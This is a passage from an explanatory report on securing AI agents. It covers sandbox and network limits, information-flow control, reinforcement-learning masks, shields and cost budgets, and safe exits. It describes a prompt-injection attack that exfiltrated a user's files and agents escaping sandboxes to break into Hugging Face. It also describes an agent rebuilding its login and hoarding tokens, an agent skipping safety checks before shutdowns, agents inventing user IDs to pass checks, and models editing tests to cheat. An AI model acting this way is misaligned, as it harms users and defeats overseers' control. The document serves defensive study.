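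Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack. If the agent cannot open the credentials file, it has no credentials to send. If its network connection blocks unapproved addresses, it can read the file but the data stays on the computer. Both limits work even if neither the agent nor the user recognises the trick. In the choice model, both reduce the action's chance of success to zero, so the agent cannot complete it even if it has been fooled into valuing it highly.

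The two limits protect against different mistakes, which is a reason to have both. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and blocks the network by default, so in a case like this it would depend entirely on the network limit. How well that limit protects depends on which exceptions it allows.

### What an approved address allows

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only addresses on an approved list. One of them belonged to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Every request went to an approved address, so the network filter allowed it.

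Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of permitted destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address permits everything the agent can do there. If the list contains the addresses *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and *F*(*d*) is the set of functions available at address *d*, then the list as a whole grants

*F*(*d*₁) ∪ *F*(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*d*ₙ).

A list with a single entry can therefore grant a great deal, and the grant grows whenever the service adds a feature.

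The flaw resembles the one at Tymshare. The filter checked the name of the destination, as the operating system had checked the name of the billing file's directory, but neither check established who the program was acting for. In Anthropic's fix, a filter inside the virtual machine passes requests to the approved service only if they carry the token issued for the user's session. Agents can still use the service, but a request with anyone else's key fails.

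*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two similar gaps. Claude Code once allowed a common network-testing command without approval, even though normal use of the command could send data out of the computer. In a larger incident at OpenAI, agents in training and evaluation used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the wider internet and to communicate between sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep separate. With some of the models' safeguards switched off, the agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

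### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws from such cases the general rule that designers should treat the language model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way, deciding whether to grant each request to open a file. In an agent, the model proposes actions, and separate software called a *reference monitor* checks each one against a written policy before it happens. The monitor must cover every route to a protected resource, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The package service violated this requirement by making unchecked requests on the agents' behalf.

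The rule applies whether or not the model is malicious. The case for the system's security has to hold for any model behind the same boundary, even one that makes a mistake, follows planted text or pursues a goal of its own. Bell and LaPadula wanted the same kind of invariant for the programs on a military computer. A good model still helps, because it proposes fewer bad actions.

If the company removes some permitted actions from an explicit policy and changes nothing else, the agent cannot reach any state it couldn't reach before, so tightening the policy cannot break an invariant that already held. It can still change which of the remaining actions the agent prefers.

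Critics object that a sufficiently capable model will find a way through any boundary, and the OpenAI incident seems to support them. The paper replies that the principles were not fully applied, since a shared service that agents could write to and send requests through was never a sealed boundary. That is correct about the package service, but it is less reassuring as a general defence because one can describe almost any escape afterwards as incomplete mediation. Designers can use the principle to look for gaps, but they may not find every one before an agent does.

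### Limits that depend on what the agent has read

*Information-flow control* makes an agent's limits depend on what it has read, whereas a fixed limit stays the same even after the agent reads a stranger's message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists the people who may read it. Labels combine when data does. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is itself untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read a memo, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a plan, the readers of a summary of both are

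{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against its policy. One rule allows an action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that led to it was trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The system would therefore stop the agent from sending the summary to Dev, even if the model generated a good reason to send it.

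Applied simply, these rules soon stop an agent from working, because once it reads one message from an outsider, its whole context counts as untrusted and it can no longer take any action that requires trust. FIDES delays this by storing untrusted text in a *variable*, which the model can pass along by name without reading the contents. To forward three emails to a colleague, for example, the model reads only the variable's name and tells the mail tool to send what it contains. If the task needs a summary, a second model without any tools writes it and puts it in another variable. An attacker's text can still spoil the summary, but it cannot influence the choice of tool or recipient.

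Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with the language model GPT-4o. Without protection, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' planted instructions. A defence in which the model discards tools that it doesn't expect to need, a form of least privilege that relies on the model's judgement, still let 20 through. With the policy checks on, none succeeded, whether the agent used variables or not. The percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack show what this cost:

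| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES recovers some of the work that the checks would otherwise prevent, but its task completion rate is still about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3% for o1, a stronger model, but it ran those tests with the policy checks switched off. That figure therefore measures how well o1 handles variables and excludes the tasks lost to enforcing the policy.

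Part of the loss should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused variable names or called tools it did not need, and in the travel setting, switching to o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68% with the checks on. Both models date from 2024. Another part of the loss comes from the policy itself. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the chat tasks, the right action depends on what the agent finds in the data. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the payment instructions in a bill. FIDES generally blocks this when the bill is untrusted, because the attacks also work by getting the agent to obey instructions in an untrusted document. A better model cannot remove that conflict, so someone has to decide which bills to trust.

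The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the confidential data behind its decisions. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Since nobody knows how to trace which parts of a language model's input shaped its output, the system has to give the output the labels of everything the model read. Over a long task, nearly everything may end up labeled untrusted and off-limits to most people, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

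### Whether tight limits make agents useless

These results support a common objection to removing authority, which is that a well-confined agent can do little useful work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and also describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security.

Microsoft gave a partial answer in its August 2026 account of its Azure SRE Agent. The agent investigates and helps repair faults in companies' cloud systems, so it needs access to systems that customers depend on. Microsoft's early difficulties came from the agent's own workarounds rather than from attackers. When its temporary access token for a code-hosting site expired during a test, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. In another test, it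 had to read a screenshot but had no tool for that, so it uploaded the image to a free service on the public internet. Both were reasonable ways to finish the job, and they were the easiest the agent had found.

Microsoft responded by moving the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine, where the agent can install software, start programs and inspect files without asking permission. By default, the machine cannot connect to anything outside. The programs that set policy and issue credentials now run elsewhere, so the agent can no longer read or change them.

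Tightly limiting access to credentials can also make an agent's work easier. When a tool needs to log in, it requests a credential as usual but receives a stand-in that is useless by itself. When the tool sends its request, a program at the boundary checks the stand-in and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each stand-in works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The agent never holds a credential that it could leak, and it no longer has to deal with expired tokens. The secure route takes no extra steps, and the agent has nothing to gain by rebuilding the login procedure.

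The agent also serves many people at once, which makes it a potential confused deputy. Someone with few rights might ask it to do something that only an administrator may do, or teach it a habit that affects an administrator's later session. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent can never widen the authority of the person it is acting for. That person's role determines which tools, memories and credentials the agent gets before it starts to reason. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can lend the agent temporary permissions for an action, but the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights.

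Microsoft's account shows that a confined agent can do useful work in a commercial product. It gives no completion rates from before and after the redesign, so it doesn't show how much the limits reduced the agent's usefulness. In the production set-up it describes, the agent's freedom is mostly to investigate. It can read without approval, but a person must approve any change, and it cannot delete anything. The product's documentation also describes an autonomous mode for customers who have come to trust the agent with a particular kind of repair. Microsoft has found gaps in the limits, including an action it had blocked in one tool that the agent could still perform through another.

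Perfect control of credentials would not have prevented one of the early failures. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. On one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because an earlier one had been safe. It had the authority to shut machines down because that was part of its job. Microsoft is now building a separate check that evaluates each proposed action against its target and the supporting evidence. The company describes this check as the least settled part of its design.

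## Blocking or penalising an action during training

When an agent needs an action for its job but should not always take it, as with the shutdowns by Microsoft's agent, a designer can try to influence the choice during training.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the training program adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The *return* is the total reward over an attempt, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Developers also train language models this way, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. In the choice model, the reward determines *V*, the value of success to the agent.

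There are four common ways to keep a learner away from an action. *Action masking* sets the action's probability to zero before the agent chooses. A *penalty* leaves the action available but deducts reward for it. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each choice and replaces unsafe ones. *Constrained optimisation* gives the agent a budget for unsafe behaviour and looks for the policy that earns the most within it. Each resembles a practice in access control:

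| Method | Similar practice in access control | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Leaving a tool out of the set a program receives | The agent never takes the action while the mask is on |
| Penalty | Logging violations and punishing them later | Nothing, though the action becomes less attractive |
| Shield | A reference monitor that checks every request | The system stays safe if the shield's model of the environment is right |
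| Cost budget | A quota | At best, the average cost stays within the limit |

### What a masked action teaches the agent

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain masking with an agent that has four options. Its neural network gives each option a score, and the probability of an option with score *l* is *e*ˡ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. If every score is 1, each option has a probability of 0.25. Now suppose the third option is invalid. The program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, and the probabilities become

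0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose it takes the first option and receives a reward of 1. Training then moves the four scores in proportion to a list of numbers called the *gradient*:

- without the mask: 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25
- with the mask: 0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33

The zero leaves the blocked option's score unchanged, so the agent learns nothing about that option, including whether to avoid it.

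This matters if someone later removes the mask. Suppose training changes the scores to 3, 0, 1 and 0, with the blocked option still at 1. With the mask on, the agent takes the first option 91% of the time. With the mask off, it takes the blocked option 11% of the time and each of the two options that training discouraged only 4% of the time. In a real network, the blocked score would drift because the same internal numbers produce all the scores, but nothing would push it in the right direction.

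Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple strategy game in which the agent earned points by harvesting resources and carrying them to a base. They used four map sizes and trained each kind of agent four times from different random starting points. The mask stopped the agent from selecting invalid units to command or attack, but the agent could still make other invalid choices. For comparison, they trained agents without a mask and deducted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action.

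| Map | Return with mask | Best return with any penalty setting | Return after removing the mask | Invalid units chosen per game after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

In games of at most 200 steps, the agents on the two largest maps spent most of their turns trying to command units they could not command. They still did much better than the agents trained with penalties, and Huang and Ontañón took this as a sign that agents keep some useful behaviour without the mask.

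Suppose a company trains an agent in a sandbox that never contains a production credential, then deploys it on a machine that has one. The agent's clean record in the sandbox is weak evidence of how it will handle the credential, because it never had a chance to misuse one. The company should either keep production credentials out of the agent's reach after training or teach and test its behaviour without that limit.

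The game does not show how often an agent would take a *harmful* action in that position. Its blocked actions were invalid, so they wasted a turn and did no damage. An agent gains nothing from an invalid action, but a harmful one may be the quickest way to finish the job, and an agent that keeps learning after deployment may discover this.

More recent agents depend on their masks even more. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. With their strongest type of network, agents trained with a mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. Agents trained without a mask scored 43.9. The masked agents' networks represented states where an action was valid almost identically to states where it was invalid, because the mask had always filtered out the invalid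 actions.

Zabounidis and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. When the agent used its own predictions as a mask, it earned 43.2. This training requires correct labels, which came from the game's rules. A company would have to label which actions its policy allows in each situation, which is much harder if the policy is a document that people interpret.

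### Masks for language models

A language model writes text, so a designer can't always list its possible actions and set the probability of some of them to zero. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead listed the allowed moves in each prompt when they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to play chess. If a model answered with any other move, it received a fixed penalty and the attempt ended.

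They then used the list to make the models explore. If a model did not find the best move in a group of attempts, the program removed the moves already tried from the list and prompted the model again, until the model found the best move or reached a limit. On 10,000 puzzles that neither model had trained on, the 3B model trained this way did better than the 7B model trained without the shrinking list. At both sizes, the models trained with the shrinking list also played full games better than their counterparts trained without it.

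The experiment was meant to improve the models' chess, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. But temporarily removing an agent's habitual choices during training makes it try others, which might help agents that overlook a secure option, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it reported failure without retrying an ordinary tool. These experiments have not shown that this works for security, and chess is an unusually easy case because a program can list and score every legal move.

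### How large a penalty should be

Suppose an unsafe action earns a reward of 10 and a safe one earns 8. The agent prefers the unsafe action if the penalty is below 2 and the safe action if it is above 2. If the monitoring program detects only half of the unsafe actions, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect. The designer therefore needs to know how much more reward the unsafe action earns and how often the monitor will detect it.

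Setting a very large penalty avoids these estimates but can make the task harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty is equivalent to a mask, in the sense that the best policy never takes the action. However, the agent still has to find that policy. In Huang and Ontañón's experiment, the heaviest penalty did worst overall. On the smallest map, agents that lost a point for each invalid action learned not to select invalid units but harvested nothing.

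The larger maps made this problem worse. An agent choosing a unit at random had a 2 in 16 chance of picking a valid one on the smallest map and a 2 in 576 chance on the largest, so it received many penalties before its first reward. The penalised agents stopped selecting invalid units in nearly every setting, but they hardly ever learned the task.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a similarly narrow range of workable penalty weights with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot received a reward for running in a wide circle and a penalty for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it earned the reward but spent a lot of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

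Discouraging an action in one situation can also discourage it in others. In Craftax, an agent can go down a staircase only when it is standing on one. Each failed attempt elsewhere lowers the score of "descend", and because the network uses shared internal numbers for different states, the score falls on staircases too. Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that before the agent first reaches a staircase its probability of descending there is at most

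*e*⁻ᴷ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* adds up the effect of the training steps so far. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 2.3%. If *K* reaches 5, it is at most 0.016%. In the actual game, it fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million.

A security penalty could have the same side effect. An agent penalised for using an administrator tool on ordinary jobs may become reluctant to use it in the rare emergency that requires it. The training tasks should therefore include some cases where the administrator tool is the right choice. Otherwise, the agent can earn full marks by avoiding the tool, and the designer won't see the problem until an emergency.

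### Replacing unsafe actions

A shield blocks unsafe actions, so the designer does not have to decide how much reward to deduct for them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a formal safety rule and a rough model of what the environment can do, both of which the designer provides. Their program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

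One example is an agent that controls the valve on a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and people draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, and 93 is the highest whole number from which adding 6 keeps the level below 100. If the agent tried to open the valve at 96 litres, a program that checked only the current level would allow it, and the level could reach 102.

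A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which is a mask that takes later consequences into account. It can also act after the agent chooses, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. An ordinary reference monitor would instead refuse the unsafe action and leave the agent to choose another.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program has to decide what reward to give the agent for proposing it. The program can penalise the proposal, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. Or it can give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

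While the shield is on, it maintains an invariant, but this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the environment. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers seldom know the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment as well as most shields require. Their shield uses a range of possible probabilities for each outcome, which a program can estimate from samples. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, and only for probabilities within that range.

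Practical difficulties have also kept shields from being widely used. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the technique is well established but has had limited use in reinforcement learning. The paper introduces software that makes a shield easier to connect to a learning agent, but someone still has to write the model of the environment. Writing that model is feasible for a water tank but much harder for an agent with a web browser.

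### Shields for language-model agents

Office procedures fall somewhere between these two cases, because a manual already sets out much of what an agent may do and in which order. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn such manuals into shields for language-model agents. One of their examples is a travel policy with three rules:

1. Check the distance before booking anything.
2. Do not fly if the distance is under 500 km.
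3. Book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

Language models translate the manual into formal rules once, before the agent starts work. Ordinary software then checks each proposed action against the rules and the history of the task. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. The shield can give this advice as text. If the designer has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, the shield can also mask words that would complete a forbidden action and make those of a useful action more likely.

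Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if the agent complied in all five runs. Without a shield, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 34% of airline tasks and 21% of retail tasks. With written advice from the shield, those rates rose to 61% and 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The shield changed the models' options when they chose an action and was not used to train them.

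Both the blocking and the advice seem to matter. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, succeeded in 51% of tasks in a domain called Operations without a shield. AgentSpec, a system that enforces fixed rules, raised this to 62%, and MENTOR's written advice raised it to 72%. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules using their own translation method, so the comparison is fairly direct, although the two systems also interpret tool results differently. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 10-point difference between AgentSpec and MENTOR could by itself be chance. In the records of individual runs, however, agents that were blocked without guidance often tried the same forbidden action again and again, which also suggests that the advice helps.

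Other agents look for a way round a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling such agents, describes results in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past a login check or found another unsafe route after the first was blocked. A block achieves little if the agent's next-best option is also unsafe, or if the agent does not know of a safe one.

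MENTOR's rules may also be wrong, since nothing guarantees that they were translated correctly from the manual. Weaker models translated it noticeably worse. A separate language model interprets free-text results while the agent works, and its mistakes can lead the shield to apply the wrong rule. The shield checks only actions, so an agent could still give a customer false information in conversation.

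### A budget for unsafe actions

Penalties require the designer to choose a price for unsafe behaviour. In constrained optimisation, the designer chooses an acceptable amount and the training program works out the price. The usual mathematical form is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Let *J*(π) be the average return of a policy π, and let *J*_C(π) be its average total cost, where the designer decides what counts as a cost. The task is to find the policy that maximises

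*J*(π), subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the budget.

Take the unsafe action that pays 10 and the safe one that pays 8. Let the unsafe action have a cost of 1 and the safe one a cost of 0, and set the budget at 0.1. If the agent takes the unsafe action with probability *q*, its average cost is *q* and its average return is

10*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 + 2*q*.

The return rises with *q*, so the best policy makes *q* as large as the budget allows. The agent then takes the unsafe action one time in ten, for an average return of 8.2. Allowing one more unit of cost would add 2 to the return, so the budget implies a penalty of 2 per unit. With that penalty, the unsafe action is worth 10 − 2 = 8, the same as the safe one.

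As long as unsafe actions earn more reward, the best policy takes as many as the limit of 0.1 allows, which here means 100 in every 1,000 tasks, although a designer might expect a good agent to stay well below that. Achiam and colleagues saw this in their simpler simulations, where the constrained quantity settled almost exactly at the limit. If even one unsafe action is unacceptable, the limit should be zero and a separate mechanism should enforce it.

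A training budget differs from a storage quota, which blocks any file that would exceed it. The budget limits an average, so it does not stop any particular action. An agent could meet the budget of 0.1 by behaving safely in nine kinds of task and unsafely every time in the tenth. An attacker who discovered this would send only tasks of the tenth kind.

### Finding the price

Many training programs find the price by trial and error. After each batch of attempts, they raise it if the agent has overspent and lower it if the agent has underspent:

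new price = old price + *η* × (measured cost − budget),

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment and the price never falls below zero.

Suppose *η* is 0.1, the penalty starts at zero, and the agent switches immediately to whichever action is worth more. At first it always takes the unsafe action, which counts as 1, so the penalty rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 per batch. After 23 batches, the penalty reaches 2.07 and the agent switches to the safe action. The penalty then falls by 0.01 per batch until it drops below 2, when the agent switches back for one batch and pushes the penalty up again. From then on, the agent takes only the unsafe action in one batch out of every ten and only the safe action in the rest.

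The average cost over those batches is exactly 0.1, but each version of the agent is either always safe or always unsafe, so a developer who stops training and releases the latest version does not get the behaviour the designer intended. Real agents change more gradually, but researchers have recognised the problem. *CSPO* (2026) describes how the standard method can overshoot and oscillate, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the method's guarantees hold only for an average over policies, which developers cannot compute for a large model.

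*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty that applies only to spending above the budget. In the example, the agent would then maximise

8 + 2*q* − *λ* × max(0, *q* − 0.1).

For any *λ* above 2, the best choice is *q* = 0.1, so the designer no longer needs to find an exact value of *λ*. The agent still uses all that the limit allows, and the limit still applies to the average rather than to each answer.

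Achiam and colleagues instead recalculated the penalty weight from scratch at every update and restricted how much the policy could change. They proved an upper bound on how far any update can exceed the limit on penalised behaviour. In their simulations, this method kept the behaviour near the limit throughout training, whereas the trial-and-error method often overshot before it settled. This is useful when a robot trains somewhere it could do damage.

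### Budgets for language models

Developers have used cost budgets to make chatbots less harmful. One method, Safe RLHF, learns two scores from people's judgements, one for how helpful an answer is and one for how harmful it is. It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). Some harmful answers can therefore remain if the others bring the average down. Later, stricter methods include one that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm.

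A small experiment in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) shows how closely a trained agent keeps to its budget. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B received programming tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions. It could ask questions before writing any code, and each question counted towards a budget. The budget limited demands on the user's time rather than security risk, but the mathematics is the same.

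Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task and its code passed 69% of the tests on average. With a budget of 0.5, it asked about 0.45 questions and passed about as many tests as before. With a budget of 0.75, two separately trained versions asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions and passed 6 to 7 percentage points more tests than the original. Versions with budgets too large to matter also improved, so part of that improvement came from the extra training itself.

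The version that asked 0.78 questions went over its limit of 0.75. Rajput and Vogelstein applied the limit only during training, so nothing stopped the model from exceeding it in the test. The excess is harmless when it only means an occasional extra question. A company that set a limit on deleted files would want a separate program to count the deletions and block any beyond the limit.

Budgets above 1.0 made no difference, because the model asked fewer questions than they allowed. A model uses its budget only while doing so improves the return. In November 2026, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* used the same kind of rising and falling penalty to limit an agent's computing costs, where going slightly over the limit also does little damage.

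### Making the safe route easier to find

Masks, penalties, shields and budgets discourage the unsafe action. A designer can also give the agent a bonus for making progress along the safe route, a technique called *reward shaping*. This helps when the route has several steps and the reward comes only at the end, since an agent learning by trial and error may stop trying the route before it reaches the reward.

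Careless bonuses cause trouble. Suppose the maintenance agent earns 4.5 points each time it requests a limited token. It could request a token, give it back and request another, collecting points indefinitely without freeing any disk space. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

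*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

Here Φ, the *potential*, is a number the designer assigns to each state, and *γ* is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth slightly less for each step it is delayed. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

The theorem works because the bonuses cancel. Let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states that the agent passes through. The bonus for the second step counts *γ* times as much as the first, so together they give

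*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels out. The same happens at every later step, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

If *γ* is 0.9 for the maintenance agent, and the potential is 5 when the agent holds a limited token and 0 at the start and the end, then requesting the token earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Finishing the job then brings a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later, so the total is zero. Giving the token back also brings a bonus of −5, so the agent can no longer gain by requesting tokens repeatedly.

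The agent still benefits from the early 4.5 points, because they encourage it to request a token before it has learned that the token is useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The designer is therefore giving the agent better starting estimates, which it can correct through experience.

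Shaping of this form therefore helps when the safe action already has the highest reward but the agent has trouble discovering it. It does not help if the unsafe action has a reward of 10 and the safe one 8. The agent may find the safe action sooner and keep to it for a while, but once it has explored enough to learn both rewards, it will prefer the unsafe one.

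## Giving the agent a safe way to stop

Reward shaping helps an agent find a safe action that already earns the highest reward, but it does not help if the safe action cannot succeed. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt loses 2 points for effort. Cheating, for example by editing the tests, loses only 1 point for effort and always produces a pass, but a monitor catches 65% of cheats and cancels the 10 points. Cheating scores 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 points on average.

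On a sound task with an 80% chance of success, honest work scores 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, so the agent does it. But if the tests contain a mistake that no honest program can satisfy, honest work scores −2, giving up scores 0 and cheating scores 2.5, so the agent cheats. It needs a *safe exit*, an action by which it stops, declines or hands over to a person without harm, and that exit has to score more than 2.5.

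The lack of such an exit contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among four patterns of behaviour behind the incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. An exit alone might not have prevented the break-in, since the other patterns and the reduced safeguards also contributed.

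Repeated failure may also change how a model chooses, beyond lowering its estimated chance of honest success. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies patterns of activity inside Claude that correspond to emotions. In one test, Claude had to write a function that met an impossible time limit. The Decoder reports that a pattern associated with desperation grew steadily as attempts failed, until Claude took a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Artificially strengthening this pattern made cheating more common, while strengthening one associated with calm made it less common. These results do not establish that Claude feels anything.

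### Choosing an exit

A designer can offer several exits, each of which is safe only under certain conditions:

| Exit | When it helps | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The right action is unclear and can wait | The situation stays safe if nobody acts |
| Decline | The task is impossible or forbidden | The agent has not yet changed anything, and it gives its reason |
| Ask | One missing fact decides what to do | Someone can answer before the delay does harm |
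| Hand over | Someone else can finish the job safely | That person has the necessary access and a record of the work so far |
| Take a reversible step | Waiting would do harm | Someone has tested the way to undo it |

The Hugging Face incident might have been shorter if the agents had asked. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check.

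When an agent stops also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Several cancelled the flight before finding that they could not make the new booking as requested. Declining at that point left the traveller without a flight, whereas declining before the cancellation would have been harmless. A designer could make the cancellation tool available only after the agent has checked the new booking.

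Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on tasks with a reason not to go ahead, such as conflicting evidence or a broken tool. Agents held back and told the user so in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they held back without explaining, which does no damage but gives the user nothing to act on. They went ahead in 19.7%, and in the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have refused. When the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of failures.

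### Coding tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. They took 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, both established coding benchmarks. Each task has a written specification and tests that check the agent's code. They then used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification.

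Every task had two altered versions. In the "one-off" version, one test expected a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification called for 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. The instructions gave the specification priority and forbade changes to the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. For SWE-bench, the researchers also ran the original correct repair against the altered tests and discarded tasks where it passed.

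They tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), and Qwen3-Coder. Each model ran in minimal and full *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its task. The minimal LiveCodeBench scaffold only accepted code and returned test results, while the minimal SWE-bench scaffold ran one batch of commands at a time. The full scaffolds added tools for running programs and editing files. The main results use the minimal scaffold for LiveCodeBench and the full one for SWE-bench, with up to ten submissions per task.

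GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%, and the average across the eight models was 38%. Cheating was less common on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On SWE-bench, models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating.

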